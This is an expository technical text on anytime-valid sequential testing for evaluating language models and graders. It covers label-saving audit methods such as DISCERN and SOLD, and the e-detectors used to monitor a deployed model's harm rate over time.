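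Much of the power loss in some comparisons comes from not knowing the effect size. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) considers 100 normally distributed observations whose mean is 0.3 standard deviations above zero. An ordinary one-sided test has 91% power. A sequential likelihood-ratio test has 79% power if it uses the true mean, but only 47% if it estimates the mean as the data arrive. The freedom to stop therefore lowers power by 12 percentage points, and estimating the mean in this particular way lowers it by another 32.

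Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report a similarly large loss. At an effect size where an ordinary test has 90% power, their e-process had 44%. They say that existing anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice the sample size to match a classical test. But in their example, an e-process designed for the true effect size would have had about 79% power. Nearly doubling the sample size is therefore a reasonable expectation for a team that has little idea how large the lead is, but it overstates the extra data needed by a team that can make a good guess.

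### Can anytime validity be free?

Koning and van Meer argue that a team can turn any fixed-sample test into an anytime-valid one with exactly the same power at the planned sample size. Before the data are complete, the team calculates the probability that the fixed test will reject, given the results so far and assuming the null hypothesis holds for the remaining data.

Suppose the team plans to collect 153 disagreements. An exact test at the 5% level rejects if grader A wins at least 88. After 100 disagreements, A has won 62, so it needs at least 26 of the remaining 53 for the test to reject. If the graders are equal, the probability of this is 0.61. The new test uses this probability as its value and rejects when the value is 1.

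If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of this probability after the next disagreement equals its current value, because it already accounts for everything known so far. It starts at 5% or less, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 1. At disagreement 153 the probability is 1 if the fixed test rejects and 0 if it doesn't, so the two tests have the same power.

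By this argument, a team can have a guarantee that holds at every stopping time without losing any power at a planned sample size, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that the team can reject early. The value reaches 1 only when no future result can change the outcome, which here happens at A's 88th win. If A wins 60% of disagreements, that takes about 147 of the 153. With a bet of 0.2, the betting test can reject after 101 disagreements, because a record of 62 to 38 gives a wealth of 16.9 and one more win for A is enough.

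A value of 0.61 is still useful if the team has to change its plans. The team can stop there, as in an adaptive trial, and test fresh data at a level of 61% instead of 5%. It can't do this if the test fails at its planned end, because a failed fixed test leaves a value of 0. This is partly why Koning and van Meer don't recommend that everyone switch to such tests.

A team can stop earlier by rejecting as soon as the fixed test is likely enough to end in rejection, a method from 1982 called *stochastic curtailment*. If the fixed test has a false-alarm probability of 4.75% and the team rejects once the probability of a final rejection reaches 95%, the overall false-alarm probability is at most 0.0475/0.95 = 5%. Because this bound is conservative, Holmes and Walker use simulation to find a more efficient threshold. They report that the method loses about half a percentage point of power and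 that raising the maximum sample size by about 2% recovers it. In their main example, the test stopped after an average of 384 observations out of about 500.

That saves 23% at 90% power. A betting test given the right bet saves about a third on average at the same power, but its limit has to be over 40% higher. Curtailment is the better choice for a team that has a firm data budget and plans to use most of it.

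Holmes and Walker also reanalysed a 19,397-participant trial of aspirin after stroke. Their test would have stopped 7 months into the 15-month record and reached the same conclusion as the full analysis. This shows that the calculation works on real data, but a single trial with a significant result can't show how often the method gives a wrong answer.

Unlike a fixed bet, all of these methods require knowing how future data behave under the null hypothesis. This is simple when two equal graders each win a disagreement with probability 50%, independently of the past. It is much harder for the weak null, which allows the win rate to vary from item to item. Koning and van Meer handle a null hypothesis with many possible distributions by taking the smallest value across all of them, but they warn that this can produce an uninteresting test whose value doesn't change until the last observation.

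### When the test does not reject

A team that runs out of labels before wealth reaches 20 has not shown that the graders are equal. Suppose A has won 80 of 150 disagreements. With a bet of 0.2, wealth is 0.36. The 95% interval for A's share of wins, using the sequence tuned for 300, is 41% to 66%. The data are consistent with equal graders, but also with a 60% win rate, which might matter a good deal to the team.

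To learn more from such a result, the team has to say in advance how large a lead would matter. It can then stop for *futility* when the data rule out a lead of that size. Sokolova and Sokolov describe two ways to do this. One is to wait until the whole confidence sequence lies below the smallest lead that matters. The other is to run a second betting game against the claim that the lead is at least that large. If d is the score difference and δ the smallest lead that matters, the second game multiplies wealth by

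1 + λ(δ − d), with λ between 0 and 1/(1 − δ).

Suppose the team would switch to A only if A wins at least 60% of disagreements. Among disagreements d is 1 or −1, so δ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With λ at about 0.208, a win for A multiplies the second wealth by 0.833 and a loss multiplies it by 1.25. If A wins 60%, the expected multiplier is 0.6 × 0.833 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1, so the game is fair. If the graders are equal, the second wealth reaches 20 after about 147 disagreements on average. The second wealth is 2.8 after the record of 80 to 70, so the team needs more labels to reach either conclusion.

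These two multipliers are 1/1.2 and 1/0.8, so the second wealth is always 1 divided by the original wealth. When the original wealth falls to 0.05, the team can reject the claim that A wins at least 60%, because betting 0.2 makes the original wealth equal to the likelihood ratio between win rates of 60% and 50%. A low wealth from a larger bet would not justify rejecting that claim.

A team may also stop because success looks unlikely. It might calculate the *conditional power*, which is the probability that the test will reject by the planned end if A has the lead the team hopes for. Stopping when conditional power is low can't cause a false alarm, since the team doesn't reject anything. But it reduces power, and it doesn't justify saying that the lead is small.

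To claim that two graders are equivalent, the team has to rule out a meaningful lead for either one. In the example, the team plays one game against the claim that A wins at least 60% and another against the claim that B does. Both games have to reach 20, which takes longer on average than the 147 disagreements for one, but the team doesn't have to split alpha between them.

The margin should refer to accuracy over all items. A 60% win rate on the items where two graders disagree means a lead of one percentage point if they disagree on 5% of items, but four points if they disagree on 20%. Equivalence is easy to show when graders almost never disagree, because two graders that disagree on fewer than 1% of items can't differ by more than one point in accuracy, and the team can estimate how often they disagree without reference labels. A later section covers tests of model updates that can end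 in approval, refusal or no decision.

### Three prompts out of 120

Rui Gao (2026), in *Deadline-Valid Replay*, ran into inconclusive results when comparing policies for using a language model under time limits. A model can give its first answer, sample several answers, explore alternatives when its confidence is low, or abstain. Gao replayed recorded runs of Qwen2.5 models on four benchmarks with three deadlines, and gave credit only for correct answers that arrived in time. Gao compared each pair of policies with an anytime-valid test that spread its stake over several bets.

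The leading policy varied by task and deadline, so a leaderboard would have shown many apparent winners. But no comparison reached a wealth of 20. The largest final e-value was 3.675, from a comparison in which the two policies' results differed on only three of 120 prompts.

If each prompt is scored 0 or 1, three differing prompts could not have produced a rejection. A winning bet can at most double wealth, so three wins multiply it by at most 8, and a rejection takes at least five wins. An e-value of 3.675 is possible only if one policy won all three prompts. Even an ordinary one-sided test, calculated once at the end, would have given p = 0.125 for those three wins. The test therefore failed to reject because too few prompts differed, not because it allowed stopping at any time.

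These data also don't show that the policies are equally good. Suppose one policy would win 75% of the prompts on which the two differ, and they differ on 2.5% of prompts, as in that comparison. With the best bet, g is 0.131 per differing prompt, so the test needs about 23 such prompts, or roughly 920 in total. Gao calculates that a Bonferroni correction for the full set of comparisons would raise the threshold to 1,440. The test would then need about 2,200 prompts. A team could have found that 120 prompts were far too few before it started, using only the rate at which the policies differ and a guess at the win rate.

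## How can human labels be saved without losing the guarantee?

Checking answers to the 2,200 prompts in the last example is cheap if a program can do it, but expensive if people have to label them. A team can skip the items on which two graders agree, have a judge score everything and correct its scores with a few human labels, or label the most informative items more often than the rest. The team can combine these approaches, and each keeps the error guarantee under conditions the team can arrange in advance.

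### Skip the items on which the graders agree

When two graders give the same verdict, their score difference is zero whatever the human label is, so the team doesn't need the label. This is true of any score that depends only on the verdict and the label, including the distance scores and asymmetric penalties for severity ratings.

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses the same fact to decide whether an updated model is worse than the one it replaces. Let D be the new model's loss on an item minus the old model's, with losses between 0 and 1, and let I be 1 if the two models give different answers and 0 if they give the same one. D is zero whenever I is zero, so D always equals D × I. The average loss difference Δ therefore satisfies

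Δ = E[D × I], and |Δ| ≤ ρ,

where E means the expected value and ρ is the share of items on which the models disagree.

As with two graders, a disagreement rate below 1% rules out a loss of more than one percentage point. The team can establish this on unlabelled traffic by betting against the claim that the models disagree on at least 1% of items. At the largest permitted bet, each agreement multiplies wealth by 1/0.99, so 299 agreements in a row raise it above 20. A single disagreement would reduce wealth to zero, so the team should bet less and expect to need more traffic.

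If the models disagree more often, the team needs labels, but only on the disagreements. In an earlier example, two graders disagreed on 5% of items and A won 60% of the disagreements. The test needed about 2,980 items on average, but only 149 of them needed labels. Balachandran proves that this saving is general. To detect a difference of ε when the disagreement rate is ρ, a method with access to the disagreements needs a number of labels proportional to ρ²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, while a method without that access needs a number proportional to ρ/ε². At a disagreement rate of 5%, access to the disagreements reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 20.

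Balachandran's method, DISCERN, starts with the label-free check and then labels a random sample of the disagreements. It can return a verdict of "safe", which means that the new model is worse by less than a tolerance ε, or "regression", which means that it is worse by any amount. A regression verdict therefore doesn't show that the new model has exceeded the tolerance. For example, if the tolerance is one point and the new model is half a point worse, both verdicts are true.

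### What the replayed audits saved

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 715 pairs of classifiers and 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The updates ranged from retraining with a new random seed to training on corrupted labels. Every item already had a label, so Balachandran could check each verdict against the truth, but the audit had access only to the labels it requested.

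In the main set of audits, the tolerance was one point. Of the 1,672 audits of updates within that tolerance, 56% ended in a certificate without using any labels. In the 163 of the 1,672 where the models disagreed on more than 1% of items, DISCERN needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling all the traffic. DISCERN raised an alarm in 651 of the 660 streams where the update was at least two points worse, and in none of the 2,406 streams where the update was no worse.

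The 56% figure depends heavily on which updates Balachandran chose. With the seven harmless types, such as mild compression of the model's weights, the two models typically disagreed on no more than about 0.3% of items. Fine-tuning a language model can change far more. The language-model pairs disagreed on up to 31% of items, and the medical fine-tune described at the start changed 9.9% of the model's decisions outside medicine. A team would need labels to certify such an update to within one point.

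DISCERN also excludes open-ended text whose quality someone has to judge. Two chatbots rarely write exactly the same answer, so there would be almost no agreements to skip. This exclusion matters less for comparing graders. Two graders that label essays "harmful" or "harmless" will often give the same verdict, and the identity then applies. It doesn't apply if the team is comparing written critiques.

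Graders that report probabilities rarely agree exactly, but when their probabilities are close, their scores are too. If graders A and B report probabilities p and q, their Brier scores differ by at most 2 × |p − q|, whatever the label. So if |p − q| averages less than 0.005, their average Brier scores differ by less than 0.01. Balachandran gives a general version of this bound for losses that change smoothly with a model's output.

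### Correct a judge with a few labels

Suppose a team wants to show that a chatbot follows its policy in more than 70% of a pool of 10,000 conversations, and the true share is 80%. A judge scores every conversation x, with m(x) = 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and its average score over the pool is μ. The team then picks a conversation at random, and a person labels it Y = 1 or 0. The *prediction-powered increment* is

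Z = μ + Y − m(x).

If θ is the true share, the average of Y − m(x) over the pool is θ − μ, so the expected value of Z is θ, however bad the judge is. The team can multiply its wealth by 1 + λ(Z − 0.7) after each label, as if Z were an ordinary score, provided the bet is small enough that no possible Z makes the wealth negative.

If the judge also passes 80% of the pool, Z is 0.8 whenever the person agrees with it, and each agreement is evidence that the true share is above 70%. Z is −0.2 when the judge passes a conversation that the person fails, and 1.8 when the judge fails one that the person passes. The table shows roughly how many labels the test needs on average with the best fixed bet. In the second and third rows, the judge's errors are split evenly between wrong passes and wrong fails.

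| Judge | Average number of labels |
|---|---|
| No judge | 116 |
| Agrees with people 95% of the time | 52 |
| Agrees with people 80% of the time | 127 |
| Always gives the opposite verdict | 428 |

A biased judge makes Z vary more, so the team has to bet less and collect more labels, but it can't create a false trend in favor of the chatbot. A judge that passes everything has no effect, because m(x) and μ are both 1 and Z equals Y.

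The judge that agrees 80% of the time is worse than no judge because the formula gives its scores full weight. The team can instead multiply m(x) and μ by a weight between 0 and 1, which it can learn from earlier labels. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* describes work by Park and colleagues (2025) that averages the wealths of tests with different weights, so the team doesn't have to choose a single weight.

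Even an accurate judge may not help when harm is rare. Suppose 5% of outputs are harmful and the team tests whether the rate is above 2%. Without a judge, the test takes about 184 labels. With a judge that flags 5% of all outputs, wrongly flags 1% and misses 1%, it takes about 206. A false flag gives Z = 0.05 + 0 − 1 = −0.95, whereas an uncorrected label can't be lower than 0. The team has to bet less because of this larger possible loss.

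Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025) show in *Prediction-Powered E-Values* that the correction works for any procedure that can be expressed in e-values, not just for averages. This includes procedures that detect a change over time. The wealth in the policy example is a simple special case.

The guarantee holds only if the team fixes the judge's scores before seeing the next label, chooses the conversations to label at random, and knows the judge's average score over the whole pool. The team may use earlier labels to improve the judge if it then recomputes that average.

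When the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the correction saves at most half of the labels, according to a result by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* cites. The 95% judge in the table saved 55%, but it was evaluating a chatbot that was right only 80% of the time. A team testing one of the strongest available models may not have a more accurate judge, so it shouldn't plan on saving more than half of its labels this way.

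### Give some items a better chance of a label

The team can give some items a higher chance of being labeled than others. Suppose a judge finds 100 of 1,000 outputs suspicious. Of these, 40 are harmful, as are 9 of the other 900, so the true harm rate is 4.9%. The team labels each suspicious output with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/10. It can then expect about 140 labels, 21 of them "harmful". Using the share of "harmful" labels as the estimate would give a harm rate of 15%.

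*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by dividing each labelled score by its probability of being labelled. A labelled harmful output from the suspicious group counts as 2, and one from the rest counts as 10. The expected total is 20 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 49, which is the true number of harmful outputs.

The team has to know the labelling probabilities because they determine the weights. If reviewers skip half of the unsuspicious outputs they receive without recording it, the real probability is 1/20, and the expected total falls to 44.5. The probabilities also have to be positive. If the team never labels unsuspicious outputs, the count misses the 9 harmful ones among them, whatever the weights.

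The recorded probability also has to account for any way the decision to label depends on the outcome. Balachandran gives the example of reviewers who add an output to the queue because a user has complained about it. If the team gives that output a weight of 10, as if it had been drawn at random, it will overestimate the harm. If the complaint arrives before the draw, the team can set that output's probability to 1 and give it a weight of 1.

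A judge can set the sampling probabilities without risking the guarantee, because the weights depend on how the team sampled, not on whether the judge was right. Balachandran reversed a judge's advice, and the intervals still covered the truth in all 48 streams. But using a judge to guide which items to label barely changed the number of labels DISCERN needed. Nearly all of its saving came from skipping items on which the graders agreed.

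The AAELI method, from *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combines unequal probabilities with a corrected judge. For each item in a stream, it computes a prediction m of the human label from the scores of several judges. If the item goes to a person with probability π, its contribution to the estimate is

m + (Y − m)/π if the person labels it, and m if not.

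The expected contribution is the true average label, whatever the prediction. AAELI begins by auditing every item at the same rate. In the paper's experiments, once it has 30 labels, it estimates which items have the least predictable human labels and sends those to people more often. It keeps every item's audit probability above a fixed minimum. Uncertainty about the human label isn't the same as disagreement between judges, since judges can agree and all be wrong.

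On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, AAELI needed about 870 human labels on average to get an interval 0.10 wide. The strongest competing method needed about 1,100, so AAELI saved 21%. Choosing items carefully can help only if some labels are much harder to predict than others, because otherwise choosing items with equal probability is already close to optimal.

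### Choose questions from a fixed benchmark

With a fixed benchmark, the team can choose which questions to evaluate instead of waiting for them to arrive. *CELEUS* uses a small language model to predict where a much larger one will go wrong, and favors questions where the prediction is likely to be furthest from the truth. Its running estimate uses the real result for every question already evaluated and the prediction for the rest, plus a weighted correction from the latest question.

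To get an interval 0.05 wide, CELEUS needed 54–62% fewer evaluated questions than a standard betting method on three benchmarks. On a pool of 115,700 questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, it needed 3,242 instead of 8,144. A version that sampled uniformly and used no small model needed 5,110, so most of the saving came from how CELEUS combines the results it already has. The predictions and targeted sampling added the rest.

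The intervals from an older method, Cer-Eval, can miss the true value too often because its proof doesn't cover how it chooses questions. It divides the questions into groups, then revises the groups using results it has already seen. *CELEUS* reports simulations in which Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when it stopped at the target width, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS.

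Hsu and Shekhar predict a new model's answers from earlier models' records on the same questions. They build a confidence interval by betting against possible values of the new model's average score and excluding a value once the bets against it have won enough. They choose questions to speed up the bets at whichever end of the interval the winnings are growing more slowly. Poor predictions can cancel the benefit, and so can the smaller bets that rarely chosen questions require. This helps explain why uniform sampling sometimes did better in their experiments.

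### A confident judge can slow the test

Many methods choose labelling probabilities that minimize the variance of the estimate. The standard rule, *Neyman allocation*, labels each item with probability proportional to the standard deviation the judge predicts for its outcome. AAELI uses a version of this rule. Minimizing variance makes sense for a fixed number of labels, but it can be a poor choice for a betting test.

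*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* explains why. It compares two versions of a model, scoring each item 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the versions give different answers on every item in a pool, and the judge's probabilities for the three outcomes are accurate. On half of the items, the judge assigns a 99% probability to only the new version being right and 0.5% to each of the other two outcomes. On the other half, it assigns 40% to only the new version being right, 40% to only the old one being right, and 20% to a tie.

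1. The outcome has a standard deviation of 0.16 on the confident items and 0.89 on the uncertain ones. Neyman allocation therefore labels a confident item about a sixth as often as an uncertain one, or 0.30 times as often as uniform sampling would.
2. The judge's average prediction over the pool is 0.4925, and its prediction for a confident item is 0.985. If the label on such an item turns out to be −1, the increment is 0.4925 + (−1 − 0.985)/0.30, or about −6.1.
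3. The team is testing whether the new version is more than 0.05 better. To keep its wealth from going negative after an increment of −6.1, it can't bet more than about 0.16.
4. If the team labels both kinds of item equally often, the worst increment is 0.4925 − 1.985 = −1.49, and it can bet up to 0.65.

With the best permitted bets, the logarithm of wealth grows about three times as fast per label under equal labelling as under Neyman allocation, even though equal labelling makes the estimate's variance about 50% higher. Under Neyman allocation, the team has to keep its bets small even if no confident prediction is ever wrong, because it fixes each bet before it knows which item it will draw.

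SOLD, the paper's proposed method, labels each item with a probability at least proportional to its *downside*, which is how far the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. In the example, the downside is 1.985 for a confident item and 1 for an uncertain one. SOLD allocates the remaining labelling probability where it would make wealth grow fastest. Mixing Neyman allocation with uniform sampling also prevents extremely small probabilities, but it sets the same minimum for every item, whatever its downside.

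The problem gets worse as the judge improves, because a more accurate judge is confident about more items. In the hardest simulated case, raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of labels Neyman allocation needed from 1,426 to 2,743, while SOLD needed 518 with the better judge. The paper didn't test AAELI, whose fixed minimum limits the weights but doesn't depend on the downside either.

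### Improved, worsened or negligible

SOLD makes one of three decisions about an update. If θ is the change in accuracy and δ is the tolerance, the update has improved the model if θ is above δ, worsened it if θ is below −δ, and made a negligible difference if θ is in between. With a tolerance of five points, the team plays four games at once:

- To declare an improvement, it has to refute the claim that the gain is at most 5 points.
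- To declare a worsening, it has to refute the claim that the loss is at most 5 points.
- To declare the change negligible, it has to refute both the claim that the gain is at least 5 points and the claim that the loss is at least 5 points.

All four games use the same labels, and the team rejects a claim when the wealth against it reaches 40. The threshold is 40 rather than 80 because a wrong decision requires rejecting one of only two true claims. If the model has really improved by 9 points, for example, the only possible mistakes are to declare a worsening or a negligible change. Each mistake requires rejecting a true claim, and the chance of rejecting any given true claim is at most 2.5%. The team can also run out of labels and stop without a decision.

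The table shows how many labels other methods needed, as a multiple of the number SOLD needed. The simulation column used pools of 3,000 prompts and an accurately calibrated judge. The other column covers four updates of Llama and Mistral models, each tested at two tolerances on exam questions from MMLU-Pro.

| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling with a corrected judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
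| Half Neyman allocation, half uniform | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Uniform sampling, no judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| DISCERN | 2.88 | 6.65 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Most of the benefit comes from correcting the judge. A team that does this and samples uniformly needs only 16–36% more labels than SOLD and avoids the risk of choosing a bad design. This approach seems a sensible starting point for a team without a specialist.

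Conditions on MMLU-Pro were unusually favorable. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was far stronger than the models it assessed, so the limit of Dorner and colleagues didn't apply. When the versions chose different options and one of them was right, the judge favored the right one at least 97.5% of the time. Simulations also showed that with an extremely overconfident judge, SOLD needed almost twice as many labels unless it refitted the judge's probabilities to the labels collected so far.

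The paper also replayed four updates between question-answering systems, such as the change from ChatGPT to GPT-4, using correctness labels from human annotators. The two systems' free-text answers were identical on at most 10% of the questions, so skipping agreements saved little. DISCERN needed 2.59 times as many labels as SOLD on average. When an update improved accuracy by only slightly more than the tolerance, even labelling every candidate took only about 1.9 times as many labels as SOLD. No method made a wrong decision in any of the 28,800 runs on the two real datasets.

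In Balachandran's own comparison, on 29 pairs of models that disagreed on 1–20% of items, DISCERN needed a median of 70 labels, compared with 2,098 for uniform labelling and 2,845 for a judge-corrected method. This seems to count against using a judge, but the judge-corrected method labelled a random half of all items, whether or not the models agreed on them, whereas SOLD treats the outcome of every agreement as known. A team with discrete verdicts should therefore first skip the items on which the models agree, then use a judge to save labels on the remaining items.

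The same approach works for comparing two graders. The outcome is 1 if only grader A matches the human label and −1 if only B does, and a third judge can predict which of them is right. The prediction could also come from A's own stated confidence, since a biased prediction increases the number of human labels needed but doesn't favor A. SOLD's decision applies to the pool it sampled from, so a claim about future traffic needs an allowance for how that traffic may differ from the pool.

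Most models are updated more than once, and a fresh 5% error allowance for each update would eventually lead to a false verdict. Balachandran divides a single allowance among all future updates, for instance in proportion to 1/k² for the k-th one. If the total is 5%, the first update gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%. The required wealth rises from 33 for the first update to about 3,300 for the tenth, which takes roughly 2.3 times as many labels. With probability at least 95%, no audit in the whole sequence gives a false verdict.

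Small permitted losses can still add up. If each of ten updates makes the model 0.9 points worse, a team with a one-point tolerance can correctly certify all ten and end up with a model that is 9 points worse. To prevent this, the team should also compare each new version with a fixed earlier one.

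## How can a safety metric be tracked after deployment?

A deployed model's harm rate can rise even when nobody has updated the model, because users find new things to ask for, attackers find new prompts, and the mix of topics changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) proposed a way to detect such a rise in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, and later monitors have built on it. Their scheme compares a bound on the harm rate from before deployment with a bound that the team keeps updating afterwards.

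### One bound before deployment, one after

1. The team chooses a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The *risk* is the expected loss, which here is the harm rate. The team also fixes a tolerance, the largest rise in risk that it will accept.
2. Before deployment, it grades a sample of outputs and calculates an upper bound U on the original risk. It does this only once, so an ordinary bound is enough.
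3. After deployment, it keeps a lower confidence bound L on the *running risk*, which is the average expected loss over all outputs so far. This bound comes from a confidence sequence.
4. It raises an alarm the first time L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

If both bounds hold and the running risk has never risen by more than the tolerance, L can't exceed U plus the tolerance. A false alarm can therefore happen only if at least one bound fails. If each fails with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

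The proof requires outputs after deployment to be independent but allows their distribution to keep changing. The lower bound must therefore cover a changing average. The empirical Bernstein sequence of Howard and colleagues, for example, meets this requirement, but a betting interval with changing stakes does not.

Uncertainty about the original risk makes the monitor less sensitive. If 10 of 1,000 outputs were harmful before deployment, the exact binomial upper bound U is about 1.8%. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, L has to exceed 2.3%, so the monitor will almost certainly raise no alarm if the true rate doubles from 1% to 2%. If 100 of 10,000 outputs were harmful, U is about 1.2% and L has to exceed only 1.7%. A team with an absolute limit, such as 1.5%, can skip U and use all of alpha for L.

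### Ignoring harmless shifts

Many drift detectors look for any change in the data. If a chatbot's users switch from coding questions to recipes in December, such a detector will eventually raise an alarm, even if the harm rate stays the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas's null hypothesis includes every shift that leaves the risk within the tolerance, so their 5% limit on false alarms still applies when users switch to recipes.

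It can be hard to guess which shifts are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small image classifier on clean handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones, tolerating an increase in error of up to ten percentage points. Only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although people would probably consider it the mildest distortion. Monitoring loss doesn't require predicting which shifts are harmful, but it does require labels for at least some outputs.

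### A good record hides a bad week

Suppose the limit is 1.5%, and the harm rate is 1% for the first 10,000 outputs and 3% from then on. After k more outputs, the expected running average is

(100 + 0.03k) / (10,000 + k),

which passes 1.5% only when k reaches about 3,300. By then the model has produced about 100 harmful outputs since the change, instead of the 33 it would have produced at the old rate. The lower bound takes longer still, because it has to allow for chance. If it sits about three standard errors below the average, as in the earlier examples, the alarm comes roughly 7,000 outputs after the change.

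The delay grows in proportion to the length of the good record. After a million outputs at 1%, even the expected average takes another 333,000 outputs to pass the limit.

Betting against the limit from the first day has the same problem. The best fixed bet for detecting a 3% harm rate doubles wealth on each harmful output and multiplies it by about 0.985 on each harmless one. After 10,000 outputs at a 1% harm rate, wealth is typically about 10⁻³⁶. If the harm rate then rises to 3%, wealth takes about 14,500 more outputs to reach 20.

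A running average is the right target for some claims, such as a promise that no more than 1.5% of all outputs since launch have been harmful, but it is a poor measure of whether the model is safe this week.

### Windows and restarts

The simplest remedy is to test only recent outputs. In a window of 500, the team would expect 5 harmful outputs at the old rate and 15 at the new one. But a short window misses small changes, and a long one is slow to show large changes. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the best length depends on the size of the change, which the team doesn't know.

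Every new window is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the team tests each week's outputs separately and raises an alarm whenever p is at most 0.05. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) shows that the average time to the first false alarm is at least 20 weeks if each p-value is valid given the earlier weeks. Without that condition, the guarantee drops to 10.5 weeks. In the worst case, the weeks are related so that exactly one false alarm occurs in the first 20 weeks and is equally likely to fall in any of them, for an average of 10.5.

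The team can instead start a new sequential test at regular intervals. If it restarts on the first of each month, a change on the 20th is diluted by at most 19 good days. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the extreme version, in which a new test starts at every output, so one always starts right after the change. The team raises an alarm when any test rejects. A 1971 theorem by Gary Lorden shows that if each test has a false-alarm probability of at most alpha, the average time to the first false alarm is at least 1/alpha.

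### Adding up the restarted bets

Shin and colleagues' *e-detector* does this without tracking thousands of tests separately. Before every output, the team adds a new stake of 1 to the money already in play, and then bets all of it. If Mₙ is the total after n outputs and Lₙ is the multiplier for output n, then

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0.

With the multipliers above, three harmless outputs leave the detector at 2.9. If the fourth output is harmful, the value rises to 2 × 3.9 = 7.8.

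After n outputs, the team has staked n units. If the harm rate has stayed within the limit, no stake is expected to grow, so the expected total is at most n. Shin and colleagues prove the same bound for stopping times, so the detector's expected value when the team stops is at most the expected number of outputs by then. If the team stops when the detector reaches 100,000, the expected number of outputs must therefore be at least 100,000. Statisticians call this expected time to the first false alarm the *average run length*.

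A long good record doesn't slow detection. Although last year's stakes have shrunk to almost nothing, the stakes the team adds after the change grow as fast as they would have on the first day.

The next table gives approximate delays for the rise from 1% to 3%, with a limit of 1.5%. The middle row uses a version of the e-detector with shrinking stakes, which the next subsection explains.

| Monitor | Limit on false alarms | Delay if the change comes after 10,000 outputs | Delay if it comes after 1,000,000 |
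|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the running average | 5% chance of ever raising one | 7,000 | 360,000 |
| E-detector with shrinking stakes | 5% chance of ever raising one | 1,900 | 2,800 |
| E-detector with equal stakes | At least 100,000 outputs on average before the first | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These figures assume the best bet for a 3% harm rate. A team that doesn't know how high the rate might go can run several e-detectors with different bets and average them, since the average is also an e-detector. Another version, based on the older CUSUM procedure, keeps only the most successful restarted bet instead of adding them all. With the same threshold, it can't raise an alarm sooner than the sum, so Shin and colleagues recommend the sum unless the team knows enough about normal conditions to calculate a lower threshold.

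They demonstrated the method on the point differences in games played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. The null hypothesis was that the team lost by at least one point on average, and the threshold was 1,000 games. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. The only assumption about the scores was that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points.

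The e-detector's null hypothesis is stricter than the running average's because it requires the expected harm rate, given the past, to be within the limit at every output. If the rate is 5% for one afternoon and 0.5% for the rest of the month, an alarm that afternoon is correct, even though the monthly average is within the limit. A team that doesn't want alarms for single bad afternoons can use a larger unit, such as the daily average.

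Some teams have no limit in mind and only want to know whether the rate has changed. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, run a detector against every possible constant rate and report the smallest value. An alarm means that no single rate explains the data. An alarm can also occur because the model has improved. The null hypothesis of a perfectly constant rate is also hard to defend for real traffic.

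### Never a false alarm, or rarely one?

A monitor can bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If that bound is 5%, a safe system has at least a 95% chance of running forever without an alarm. A monitor can instead bound the average run length, so that a false alarm takes a long time on average, though one may still be certain eventually.

To get the first promise from an e-detector, the team makes each new stake smaller than the last, so that their total never exceeds 1. The detector is then an ordinary e-process, and the team raises an alarm when it reaches 20. But a change after a million outputs has to be detected with very small stakes, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table's middle row uses Saha and Ramdas's version, in which the stake at output s is proportional to 1/(s × log²(es)), where e is the base of natural logarithms. The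 delay rises from 1,900 to 2,800 outputs when the good record is a hundred times as long, which many teams could accept.

The choice depends mostly on what happens after an alarm. If the team will withdraw the model from service, one false alarm in ten years may be too many, and the stricter guarantee is worth a longer delay in detection. The faster detector is better if someone will just spend an hour reading recent outputs, because the team can then tolerate an occasional false alarm. The team can also run both, using the fast one to trigger a review and the slow one to trigger a withdrawal.

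The average run length is counted in outputs, so the team has to convert it into time. If the team grades 1,000 outputs a day, a threshold of 100,000 means at least 100 days on average before a false alarm. But a team that tracks 200 metrics this way, resetting each detector after an alarm, could see two false alarms a day.

A monitor can also have a long average run length and still be likely to raise a false alarm early. Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of raising a false alarm on the first output and otherwise raises one after 200,000 outputs. Its average run length is just over 100,000, but it would be too unreliable to use. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore supplements the average with limits on the probability of a false alarm by fixed times.

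E-detectors already meet such limits. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that with a threshold of b, the probability of a false alarm within the first t outputs is at most t/b. With a threshold of 100,000, that is at most 1% for the first 1,000 outputs. If the length of the monitoring period depends on the data, the same bound holds with the expected length in place of t. The paper also proves the converse, that any alarm rule with this property is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold, so a team that wants early protection as well as a long average time before a false alarm loses no options by using e-detectors.

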